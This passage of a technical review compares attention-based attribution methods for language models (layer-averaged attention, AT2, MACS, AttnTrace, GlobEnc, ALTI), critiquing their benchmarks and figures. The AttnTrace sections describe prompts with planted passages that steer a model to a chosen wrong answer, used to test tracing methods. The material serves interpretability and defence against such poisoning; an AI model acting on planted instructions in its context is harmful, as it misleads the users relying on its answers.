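For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues list an averaged attention score of 0.30 for the start token and 0.14 for each of the five words, so "France" scores the same as "of". The scores are also identical whether the word being explained is "Paris" or "known", both of which the model could write next. Their DePass scores change with that word. "France" gets 5.06 for "Paris" and 1.80 for "known".

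The five-way tie may be partly due to how Hong and colleagues scaled the scores. Raw attention to the start token is usually far above 0.30. If the raw averages were 0.80 for the start token and 0.04 for each word, softmax would turn them into 0.30 and 0.14. It would also shrink any small differences between the words until rounding hid them, so the words may have had an order that the printed figures don't show. The scaling would not explain why the scores are the same for both targets, which is a property of the average itself.

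It is less clear that leaving out the start token raised the average's score in the ablation test. Removing an attention sink such as the start token can disrupt the model badly, so a ranking that puts this token first might score well for disruption and still be useless. Excluding the start token makes the test more meaningful, but the results then apply only to rankings that also exclude it.

The choice of questions probably helped as well. When the answer is one or two words from the passage, a method can do very well by ranking those words first, because removing them takes away the answer and keeping them may be enough for the model to repeat it. Questions that require comparing two paragraphs would be a harder test.

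Jantsch and colleagues also did not compare their method with leave-one-out, any surrogate-model method, or AttnLRP, from which LTP takes its treatment of softmax. AttnLRP clearly beat integrated gradients in its developers' own tests on Llama 2, so averaged attention might not have come second on SQuAD if AttnLRP had been included.

All results come from a single run, but repeating it would probably change little because the methods and ablations involve almost no randomness. The lack of margins of error in the tables is a more serious gap, because readers can't tell how much the scores would vary with a different sample of questions or reviews.

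One inconsistency suggests the variation could be large. For LTP on IMDb with Llama 3.1, the main results give a total of 30.2, but an appendix gives 38.3 for what should be the same settings. This 8-point difference exceeds the average's 5.5-point lead over LTP with Llama 2, so that lead is weak evidence that the average is better, though it still counts against the claim that LTP always wins. LTP's lead of almost 19 points with Llama 3.1 is much harder to explain as noise.

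### Same datasets, different models

An earlier study shows that the average can work well for one model and badly for another on the same datasets. In *ContextCite* (2024), the researchers used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

- TyDi QA, with questions about a whole Wikipedia article
- Hotpot QA, with questions that require information from several documents
- CNN DailyMail, with news articles to summarize

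The study ranked sentences instead of tokens, scoring each sentence by the sum of its tokens' averaged attention. It then measured how much the log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and calculated the linear datamodeling score.

The average came close to ContextCite's surrogate model with Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly with Phi-3-mini, and the researchers concluded that attention is not consistently reliable for this purpose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later found that the average also did quite poorly with the newer Phi-3.5-mini.

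The datasets and the scoring method were the same for both models, so difficult texts or a bad way of combining tokens can't easily explain why the average failed with only one of them. The models wrote different answers, so the sentences that mattered may have differed somewhat, but a difference in how the two models use attention is the more likely cause.

It also shows that leaving out the start token is not enough. The average still failed with Phi-3-mini when ranking sentences, which excludes that token automatically.

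ContextCite had an advantage in this comparison because it learns its scores from ablations like those in the tests, so coming close to it is a good result for averaged attention. But this advantage can't explain the difference between Llama and Phi, because ContextCite had it with both models.

The researchers also tried attention rollout and found it less effective than the average. This agrees with Jantsch and colleagues' results, even though one study deleted whole sentences and the other zeroed single tokens. ContextCite also beat the average and the other baselines in further tests, which included Mistral-7B and, on two of the datasets, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

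### Similar attention, different effects

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) may explain why the average works for some models and not for others. The study compares different models' token scores on the same texts to test whether an open model can explain the outputs of a closed one. Averaged attention was very similar across models, with squared correlations between 0.75 and 0.98, but ablation scores agreed much less.

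If two models give nearly the same averaged attention to every word of a text, but the effects of removing words differ substantially between them, the attention scores can't closely match those effects in both models. For example, if removing a certain word changes only the first model's answer, a ranking that puts this word at the top is right only for that model.

This argument depends on which tokens the correlations include. If they include the start token or other sinks that all the models share, a few very large scores could produce a high correlation even when the models rank the ordinary words quite differently. Comparing the models again without the sinks would show how similar their rankings of those words are.

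The result also weakens the case for using an open model's attention to explain a closed model's answers, since similar attention would not show that the same passages determined both models' answers. Removing a passage from the prompt and asking the closed model again tests that passage's effect directly, without needing the model's attention weights.

### Other tests of the average

Hong and colleagues also compared DePass with layer-averaged attention on indirect object identification. In one example, Eleanor and Deanna are thinking about a trip, Eleanor wants to give a watermelon to someone, and the model should continue with "Deanna". As on Known 1000, deleting the tokens that DePass ranked highest did more damage than deleting those that averaged attention ranked highest.

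When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, however, the methods performed similarly, and the attention-based ones did slightly better. Hong and colleagues suggest that attention-based rankings preserve more of a text's general structure. If so, part of their success comes from keeping the prompt readable rather than from finding the words that decided the answer. The same could be true in any recovery test, including the one by Jantsch and colleagues.

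There is less evidence for long prompts. The longest texts in *ContextCite* were Wikipedia articles averaging 166 sentences, and the study excluded texts that did not fit in a window of about 8,000 tokens. In *AttnTrace*, prompts averaged 10,600 to 18,400 words in three datasets, and 72% to 81% of the passages that averaged attention ranked in the top five contained planted instructions. This is a good result for such long texts, but it measures how well averaged attention locates planted instructions rather than how faithful its ranking is.

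Soft perturbation could provide another test of layer-averaged attention if the very small attention scores were rescaled first. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a version that keeps each whole token with a probability equal to its score. The test therefore keeps more of the text for methods with higher scores, which can look more faithful for that reason alone.

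Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If 100 tokens each have a score of 0.003, an exponent of about 0.21 raises the scores to 0.3, and the test keeps 30 tokens on average. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ to see whether a method finds a small set of sufficient tokens or covers the evidence more broadly. Their attention baseline uses only the last layer, so their comparison doesn't test layer-averaged attention.

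### Which conditions go with success?

The table separates what the studies measured from what one can only infer from them.

| Condition | What the studies measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer contained in a passage | The average achieved 86% to 97% of LTP's lead over chance with four models | It works because the model copies the answer from the words it attends to |
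| Fact recalled from memory | The average achieved 40% to 61% of LTP's lead with six models | Feed-forward blocks do work that attention weights don't record |
| Verdict based on a whole review | The average did much worse than LTP with Llama 3.1 and slightly better with Llama 2 | Spread-out or conflicting evidence makes the average less faithful |
| Choice of model | On the same datasets, the average did well with Llama-3-8B and poorly with Phi-3-mini | The useful signal is easier to lose in the average for some models |
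| Start token left out | The average succeeded and failed under this condition | Leaving it out improves the ranking |

Jantsch and colleagues attribute their results to how the evidence is distributed. In SQuAD and Known 1000, a prediction depends on a short piece of text, and several methods do well. In IMDb, the sentiment is spread over many words, and they argue that LTP does better there because it follows the content as well as the attention.

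This explanation doesn't fully fit the figures, because the evidence is just as concentrated in Known 1000 as in SQuAD, yet the average came much closer to LTP on SQuAD. The tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. A SQuAD answer is in the passage, so the model can attend to it and copy it. The name "Amazon" does not appear in "Audible.com is owned by", so the model has to produce it from what it learned in training. Attention can carry information about "Audible.com" to the last position, but the attention weights don't show how the model turns that information into "Amazon".

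The copying explanation has a weakness too. In the example with Eleanor and Deanna, the answer also appears in the prompt, but the average still did worse than DePass. The model has to choose between two names, and the second mention of "Eleanor" matters because it rules that name out. Copying may therefore favour the average only when the model can find the answer without having to exclude an alternative. Comparing SQuAD questions that have one plausible answer with those that have several would help to settle this.

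Conflicting evidence, rather than spread-out evidence, may explain the IMDb result. One review in the paper calls a film superb but complains that a scene was too short. LTP's scores have a sign, so it can rank the complaint last when the verdict is positive. If the test keeps only the top-ranked words, the complaint is missing and the model may become even more confident. Averaged attention can't separate praise from complaints, so it may keep both. LTP's recovery score of 99.5 with Llama 3.1 fits this explanation, because the model kept nearly all of its original confidence on average even though most of the review was missing for much of the test.

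But signed scores don't guarantee a better ranking. Integrated gradients and DePass also have signed scores, and with Llama 3.1 they scored 11.1 and −15.8, both below layer-averaged attention. With Llama 2, layer-averaged attention beat every signed method, even though it is unsigned. Comparing reviews that only praise a film with reviews that mix praise and complaints would show how much the missing sign matters.

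IMDb is also a less sensitive test for Llama 3.1 than SQuAD. When Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens in random order, the disruption score was 84.4 on IMDb and 50.6 on SQuAD, so the model still gave its answer a high probability with much of the review gone. One reason may be that IMDb has only two possible answers, and the model can give one of them a high probability even without any input text. This makes a good ranking harder to distinguish from a random one. The lower sensitivity can't fully explain the average's low score, since LTP did much better under the same conditions.

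The evidence on attention sinks is the weakest. In both main studies, the ranking never included the start token, so neither can show what difference excluding it made. Sinks within the passage, such as full stops, could still rank high, but the average did well on SQuAD. The missing experiment would rank the same texts with and without the start token, and with and without punctuation, then remove the same number of ordinary words from each ranking and compare the effect on the output.

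## Which heads, layers and tokens should count?

Attention weights can contain useful information about an output even when their plain average ranks tokens badly. On Phi-3-mini, for example, the average may have failed because it mixed a few informative heads with many uninformative ones. Several methods therefore still use attention weights but combine them differently, by learning how much weight to give each head, looking for attention that stays strong from layer to layer, leaving out some layers, or counting only the most-attended tokens of a passage.

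### Learning a coefficient for each head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, replaces the average with a weighted sum. Let $\bar{a}_j^{(l,h)}$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to source $j$, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer tokens. The score of the source is

$$s_j = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_j^{(l,h)}$$

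where $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. If all coefficients are equal, this gives the same ranking as layer-averaged attention. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 coefficients, which stay the same for every text.

Suppose one head gives sources A and B attention scores of 0.05 and 0.01, and a second head gives them 0.02 and 0.20. Averaging the heads ranks B first, by 0.105 to 0.035. Weighting the first head by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 instead ranks A first, by 0.047 to 0.029.

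The coefficients come from ablations:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts with the model's own responses, and choose sentences from the responses as the outputs to explain.
2. For each example, make 32 random ablations that remove each token of the source text with a probability of one half. Record the probability of the original sentence each time.
3. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
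4. Adjust the coefficients until these predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the actual probabilities.

Training starts with equal coefficients, which give the plain average, and changes them only where the ablation results support it. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. A surrogate model fitted separately to each example needs at least 32 passes per example for similar results, so AT2 saves computation only when explaining more than about 2,000 examples.

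### How well do the learned coefficients work?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets. The tasks were summarizing news articles and answering questions from Wikipedia articles, web pages or several documents. They measured how much the log-probability of a sentence fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and calculated the linear datamodeling score.

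AT2 did better than both the plain average and a gradient method. It was about as good as surrogate models fitted to each example with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the average did badly. That model's attention weights therefore contained the information needed for a good ranking, but averaging obscured it.

The learned coefficients may explain why the average works better on some models than on others. On Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers would mix them with many heads that carry little information about the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, large coefficients were spread more evenly over the layers. This is a good candidate explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

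AT2 has an advantage in these tests because its training optimizes almost the same quantity that the linear datamodeling score measures and removes tokens in the same way. The per-example surrogate models have that advantage too, so it can't explain why AT2 matches them. It may explain part of AT2's lead over the average.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by using the scores to decide which passages to keep in prompts from Hotpot QA, where each question needs two passages and the rest are distractors. They had the model answer again from the shortened prompt. Over 4,000 questions, keeping the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers more than keeping those chosen by the average or by a surrogate model with 32 ablations.

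AT2 also works on a model's written reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored parts of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B wrote before its final answer. They used reading questions that require some arithmetic or logic and opinion questions about world affairs. As with documents, AT2 did better than the average and the gradient method and came close to the surrogate models.

The methods differed in selectivity on one randomly chosen opinion question. With a surrogate model using 256 ablations, two sentences of the reasoning received at least a fifth of the highest score. Five did with AT2 and eight with averaged attention. All three sets included the same two sentences, but averaged attention did not separate them from the rest.

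Better coefficients do not remove every weakness of attention. AT2 still gives the same scores whichever next word the model picks. Its formula allows negative coefficients, and therefore negative scores, but each coefficient's sign is set for the head and does not reflect what the token contributed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that a sum of attention weights misses interactions between tokens.

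Other research supports the idea that heads differ greatly in importance. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) estimates each head's contribution to a classifier's decision and finds that a few heads dominate while most contribute little. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025), a study of image models, weights each head by a property of its attention matrix rather than by learned coefficients. A classifier trained on the resulting scores did better than one trained on simple averages.

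In the same study, however, random head weights did better than equal ones when the researchers masked the top-ranked parts of an image. Beating the plain average is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads, and random weights would be a useful additional baseline. AT2 was not compared with random weights, though they seem unlikely to have matched a surrogate model fitted to each example.

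### Strong attention in layer after layer

MACS, short for Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score, is the method by Lan and colleagues that takes the maximum over heads and multiplies over layers. It needs no training. Leaving out the step that redistributes attention from earlier answer tokens, the score of token $j$ for query position $i$ is

$$s_j = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \left( 0.2 + 0.8 \max_h a_{ij}^{(l,h)} \right)$$

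Multiplying numbers ranks tokens in the same order as averaging their logarithms. MACS is therefore still a kind of layer average that weights every layer equally, but the logarithm makes an increase in a layer's maximum count more when that maximum is low. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds about four times as much to the average as raising it from 0.9 to 1.

MACS favours steady attention over a single peak. Suppose one token has a maximum attention of 0.3 in each of four layers, while another has 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the other three. Both average 0.3, but MACS gives the first token $0.44^4 = 0.037$ and the second $0.92 \times 0.28^3 = 0.020$, so the first ranks higher.

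Steady attention across layers is a reasonable sign that a token is important, but some important tokens may not receive it. For example, a model could copy a word from a passage in a single layer and never attend to it again. Attention sinks also receive steady attention, so a full stop that many layers attend to could rank high without being important.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama-3.1-8B on the 350 SQuAD 2.0 questions described earlier. The answer-span score in the table measures how highly a method ranks the tokens of the annotated answer. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scored 0.113. The removal score is the symmetric relevance gain, calculated from how similar the new answer is to the original. The memory and speed figures come from a separate test on 70 news articles.

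| Method | Answer-span score | Removal score | Peak memory (MB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | – | 16,088 | 7.46 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 17,998 | 5.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24,112 | 3.49 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16,253 | 1.66 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42,649 | 3.04 |

MACS and AttnLRP were practically tied on the removal test. Their margins of error on the answer-span score, about 0.03 each, also overlap. With perplexity in place of similarity, AttnLRP was again slightly ahead (−0.126 against −0.118, where lower is better). MACS therefore did about as well as AttnLRP, which needs a backward pass, while adding 1,910 MB of memory instead of 8,024 MB.

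The paper's percentages understate these differences because they divide by the larger figure. Rollout's extra memory is listed as 62%, but it is 165% of what the model needs alone. The 165% is probably still too low for long texts, because the averages for rollout and AtMan leave out the articles on which those methods ran out of memory or took too long.

The removal test covered only the first 20% of tokens in each order. Masking the tokens that MACS ranked highest reduced the similarity score to 62% of its original level on average, and masking those it ranked lowest reduced it to 93%. This is a good test of whether a method finds the few most important tokens, but it gives little evidence about the order of the rest.

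Lan and colleagues also changed one part of MACS at a time and measured the answer-span score again:

| Version | Answer-span score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.601 |
| Mean over heads instead of maximum | 0.570 |
| Minimum over heads instead of maximum | 0.443 |
| No constant added before multiplying | 0.546 |
| No redistribution of attention from earlier answer tokens | 0.600 |

Using the maximum instead of the mean helped, but the version with the mean still scored about the same as AttnLRP. Adding a constant mattered more, though its size made little difference. Raising it from 0.2 to either 0.5 or 0.8 gave 0.599.

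All these versions multiply over layers, and the study has no layer-averaged baseline, so it doesn't show whether multiplying is better than adding. Jantsch and colleagues tested the same Llama model on SQuAD and found that the plain average came close to the best method and was far ahead of rollout, so the average might have done well here too.

In about 98% of the examples, MACS located the answer best at a step before the model began to write it. Lan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model looks up the answer in advance. The finding could help in choosing a query position, because the rows for the answer's own tokens may come too late. But the researchers could pick the best step only because they already knew the answer, and someone explaining an unfamiliar output would have to choose without that knowledge.

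### Leaving out layers

A cruder alternative to learning coefficients is to drop some layers from the average. In language models, the first layers are the obvious candidates. In the earlier example of a 32-layer model with strong attention sinks, the first two layers supplied 37.5% of the attention that decided the ranking. Without them, the ranking would depend only on the other 30 layers.

The most direct evidence for skipping early layers comes from image models. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, add up a method's scores from the middle layer onwards:

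$$s_j = \sum_{l=\lceil L/2 \rceil}^{L-1} s_j^{(l)}$$

where the layers have numbers from 0 to $L-1$. They tested this on three image classifiers with 5,000 photographs and 2,000 X-rays, by removing and inserting parts of each image in rank order. When they dropped the early layers one by one, two starting points stood out, the very first layer and the middle one. For plain attention weights, they chose the version that starts in the middle as the best to enter in their final comparison.

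Adding attention weights over all layers gives the same ranking as averaging them, so this compares the full average with an average over the second half of the layers. But Mehri and colleagues left text models for future work. An image model divides a picture into patches that all start with similar kinds of content, whereas a language model's early layers process word pieces, word order and grammar, so the middle layer may not be the right place to start averaging in both.

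For text, *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) compares layers of RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT. Instead of using attention weights, the method multiplies the vectors after a chosen layer by their gradients, then uses the model's word-prediction component to work out which input tokens those vectors represent. The score therefore includes only what happens after that layer.

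They measured the model's accuracy as they revealed or hid tokens in order of importance, and calculated the area under each curve.

| Starting point | Film reviews: revealing (higher is better) | Film reviews: hiding (lower is better) | News topics: revealing | News topics: hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Input vectors | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
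| Layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Best layer | 0.867 (layer 7) | 0.609 (layer 7) | 0.895 (layer 6) | 0.739 (layer 6) |

Starting at a middle layer clearly helped on both datasets. The best layer's lead may be slightly overstated, because Hou and Castanon picked that layer using the same test that measured its lead, but layer 6 did well on both tasks. They suggest that early layers mostly add information about word order and grammar, which is noise when explaining a classification.

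The result supports ignoring early layers more than averaging attention over later ones, because Hou and Castanon map the vectors back to input tokens and averaging does not. If the vector at "cabinets" mostly represents "key" by layer 7, their method can credit "key", while a late-layer average still credits "cabinets".

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* reports that the first layer's heads contributed in a similar pattern whether the classifier's prediction was right or wrong and whichever class it chose, with the same head dominating in every case. These contributions therefore reveal little about why the model made a particular decision.

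Using only late layers is risky in causal decoders. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used a gradient method to measure how much each position contributes to the next-word prediction at each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window along each text so that every word appeared in every position in the window.

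The last two of the ten words had 30% to 40% of the importance in the early layers, compared with 20% under an even split. In the final layer, nearly all the importance was on the last word. The pattern was almost the same for eight natural texts and one with its words scrambled, so it comes from the model and not from the meaning of the texts.

Earlier words still affect the prediction. The prediction depends on the vector at the last position, which has collected information from the other positions by the final layer. This may also be why last-layer attention did much worse than the full average on SQuAD with Qwen3-4B.

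The best range of layers probably differs between models, as AT2's coefficients also suggest. Without ablations, it seems sensible to compute the average with and without the first few layers and see whether the top tokens change. If they do, removing each version's top tokens from the input can show which version is better.

### When a passage's tokens dilute its score

In long prompts, people usually want to rank passages instead of tokens. The baseline in *AttnTrace* scores each passage by averaging the layer-averaged attention of all its tokens. This can give an important passage a low score, because attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens.

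Suppose passage A has 100 tokens, five with an attention score of 0.0100 and 95 with 0.0002. Passage B also has 100 tokens, all with a score of 0.0008. The averages are about 0.0007 for A and 0.0008 for B, so B ranks first, although every token in B gets less than a tenth of the attention that each of A's top five gets.

*AttnTrace* therefore averages only the $K$ highest-scoring tokens of each passage. With $K = 5$, A scores 0.0100 and B scores 0.0008. The top tokens are often full stops. In the paper's experiments, $K$ between 5 and 10 worked best, and results gradually worsened above that range.

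### When several passages share the attention

A second problem arises when several passages support the same output. The model may attend to all of them, and each then gets a smaller share of attention than it would alone. *AttnTrace* calls this attention dispersion.

It follows from the softmax function. Suppose $m$ tokens in the prompt are relevant and their scores before softmax differ by at most $\Delta$. Each of the other $m-1$ tokens then adds at least $e^{-\Delta}$ times as much to the softmax denominator as the highest-scoring one. The largest attention weight among them therefore can't exceed

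$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the scores differ by at most 0.5, this limit is 0.62 for two tokens, 0.29 for five and 0.15 for ten. If all $m$ tokens have identical scores, it is $1/m$.

The study also measured the attention weights, because a limit on the largest weight doesn't show how large the weights are. The researchers planted more and more passages supporting the same answer, and removed ordinary passages to keep the prompt's length constant. The largest attention weight on a planted token, averaged over layers and examples, fell steadily.

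Dispersion is a milder form of the redundancy problem that affects leave-one-out. If two passages are interchangeable, leave-one-out may score both at zero, while attention might split the score about evenly between them. Each may then rank below an unrelated passage that contains a strong attention sink.

The remedy is to score the passages in smaller groups. *AttnTrace* draws a random 40% of the passages, runs the model on these with the original answer appended, and scores each passage by its top five tokens. It repeats this for $B = 30$ random subsets and averages:

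$$s_t = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[t \in C_b]\; e_b(t)$$

Here $C_b$ is the $b$-th subset, $e_b(t)$ is the score of passage $t$ in that subset, and $\mathbb{1}[t \in C_b]$ is 1 if the subset contains the passage and 0 otherwise. If there are five relevant passages, each competes with the other four in the full prompt, but with only about 1.6 of them on average in a subset that contains it.

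The formula adds some avoidable noise. It divides by 30 for every passage, but a passage appears in about 12 subsets on average, and by chance one can easily appear in 9 and another in 15. The second would then score two-thirds higher just because it appeared more often. Dividing by the number of subsets that contained the passage would correct this.

### Comparing three ways of using attention

*AttnTrace* ran its experiments on prompts with planted passages that led the model to a particular wrong answer. The table shows what share of the five top-ranked passages were planted, for the plain average, AT2 and the study's own method.

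| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: average | AT2 | *AttnTrace* | Qwen-2-7B: average | AT2 | *AttnTrace* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Hotpot QA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
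| MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The method with top tokens and random subsets came first in every row, and in most rows it beat the average by a wide margin. Leave-one-out found only 17% to 34% with Llama, as one would expect when several planted passages support the same answer.

Like the SQuAD test of MACS, this test measures localization. It comes closer than most to testing faithfulness, however, because the model almost never gave the wrong answer without the planted passages. In a removal test on MuSiQue with three planted copies, the share of cases where Llama gave the planted answer fell from 77% to 1% after the researchers removed the five top-ranked passages. They did not repeat this test for the average, so it confirms that the new method works but does not show how much better it is than averaging by this measure.

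The method also found most of the relevant content when the output depended on several passages jointly. When the researchers split that content into four pieces that the model had to combine, the top five passages included 77% to 87% of the pieces. A random subset contains all four pieces only about 2.5% of the time, but the method can still find them because it supplies the original answer in every run, and the answer's tokens can attend to one piece even when the others are missing.

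This strength also calls for caution, because in many of the subsets the model would not have generated the answer it is given. In those cases, the scores describe how the model processes a supplied answer rather than how it would generate one.

The 30 runs make the method slower than averaging. It took 6 to 44 seconds per output with Llama, but most methods that repeatedly remove passages took far longer. Shorter prompts also save memory. For a 30,000-token prompt, peak memory use fell from 74.8 GB with the plain average to 39.9 GB.

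### Do learned coefficients transfer to other tasks?

One objection to AT2 is that different tasks may rely on different heads, so coefficients learned from questions about documents might be no better than the average, or even worse, for another kind of output.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training one version of AT2 on the same dataset as the test and another on a general collection of instructions with accompanying texts. The two did about equally well. For written reasoning, the general version was trained on exam-style problems in law, logic and mathematics and still worked on opinion questions. Coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

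AT2's results in *AttnTrace* look less favourable. It beat the plain average on the first three datasets with both models, but on the last three it was 9 to 24 percentage points worse with Llama and up to 5 points worse with Qwen. The paper attributes the worse results to attention dispersion and coefficients that don't generalize. Dispersion can't fully explain the gap, because it also affects the plain average.

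Poor generalization is a possible explanation, but Natural Questions, Hotpot QA and MS MARCO are also among the datasets on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that general coefficients worked well. If transfer failed, the cause was something about the planted passages, not the type of question.

Passage length may be a simpler explanation. AT2 adds up the attention of all tokens in a passage, while the baseline in *AttnTrace* averages it. This makes little difference on the first three datasets, where *AttnTrace* cut the documents into 100-word segments, but the last three use retrieved texts, which can differ in length. If the planted texts were shorter than the others, adding would lower their rank however good the coefficients were. Repeating the comparison with AT2's scores divided by passage length would show which explanation is right.

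The evidence for transfer also covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. In every test, the model had a text or its own written reasoning to draw on. None of the tests involved classifying reviews or completing facts from memory, where the plain average did only about half as well as the best method. The coefficients are specific to one model, so a new model needs its own 64,000 training passes.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) aims more directly at transfer between tasks. It trains a small network on the attention in BERT's last layer, keeping all 12 heads separate. For each token, the network receives 24 numbers, which are each head's attention from the classification token to that token and from that token to the classification token. The second direction is an unusual choice, because in the last layer a token's attention to the classification token changes only that token's final vector, which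 an ordinary BERT classifier doesn't use. This attention may help predict which tokens matter, but it can't be how they affected the decision.

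## What is gained by following more than the attention weights?

Attention weights don't show what an attended vector contained or what the rest of the layer did with it, no matter how one weights the heads and layers. Several methods therefore measure how much each token contributes to a layer's whole output, then combine these contributions across layers. On BERT-size encoders, these methods ranked tokens far better than attention rollout. The largest gain came from following the contributions into the classifier, so that the scores show whether a token counts for or against a particular class. There is less evidence for large decoders, where a plain average of attention weights has sometimes done better.

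### From attention weights to contributions

Kobayashi and colleagues measured a token's contribution to a single attention step by the length of the vector it adds. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended this to almost the whole layer. Their method starts with the vector that position $j$ adds to position $i$, summed over heads. If $j = i$, it also includes the vector that arrives through the residual connection:

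$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h a_{ij}^{h} f^h(x_j) + \mathbb{1}[i=j]\, x_i$$

The layer then normalizes the sum $z_i$ of these parts, and GlobEnc does the same to each part:

$$g(z_{i \leftarrow j}) = \frac{z_{i \leftarrow j} - m(z_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(z_i)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the part's entries, $s(z_i)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the whole vector, and $\gamma$ is a learned list of scaling factors. A BERT layer has a second normalization after the feed-forward block, and GlobEnc repeats the step there. GlobEnc leaves out what the feed-forward block adds, because the output of a non-linear function can't be divided exactly among tokens. The length of each final part gives one number per pair of positions, which yields a matrix for each layer. GlobEnc multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does.

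Modarressi and colleagues tested this on the smaller BERT with three classification tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the average rank correlation with gradient times input. All rows use rollout to combine the layers.

| Contribution measured by | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
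| Attention weights, residual share fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths with residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

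Accounting for more of the layer can make the ranking worse. Including the first normalization without the second ruined it. The most extreme scaling factors in the two normalizations tend to oppose each other, and Modarressi and colleagues suspect that their effects partly cancel out.

Agreement with gradients is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. Both gradient times input and GlobEnc give higher scores to longer vectors, which may explain part of the correlation.

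Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used ablation instead. They also replaced vector length with a different measure. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each token's part $T_{ij}$ is to the attention block's whole output $y_i$, after the residual connection and the first normalization:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik} \rVert_1)}$$

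Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which is less sensitive than Euclidean length to the few unusually large entries that Transformer vectors often have. ALTI then combines the layers by rollout.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (2, 1), (3, −3) and (−3, 3), which add up to an output of (2, 1). Their lengths are 2.2, 4.2 and 4.2, so ranking by length puts the first token last. ALTI gives the first token a score of 1 and the others 0, because the second and third cancel out. But removing only the second token would change the output to (−1, 4), so its score of 0 wrongly predicts the effect of removing it.

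The next table shows comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2, two sets of longer reviews, and the task of predicting whether a masked verb is singular or plural. Higher scores are better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
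| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc performed much better than rollout but no better overall than integrated gradients. ALTI clearly outperformed both. Its Yelp score is listed as 0.221 in another table in the paper, which would still be the highest. ALTI also had the best or joint-best sufficiency on all four datasets.

Much of ALTI's lead comes from its distance measure. Ferrando and colleagues got a comprehensiveness of 0.134 on SST-2 when they combined plain vector lengths by rollout, and 0.300 with a version of ALTI that differed only in using distances instead of lengths. Adding the layer's second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference.

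### Testing each contribution by removing it

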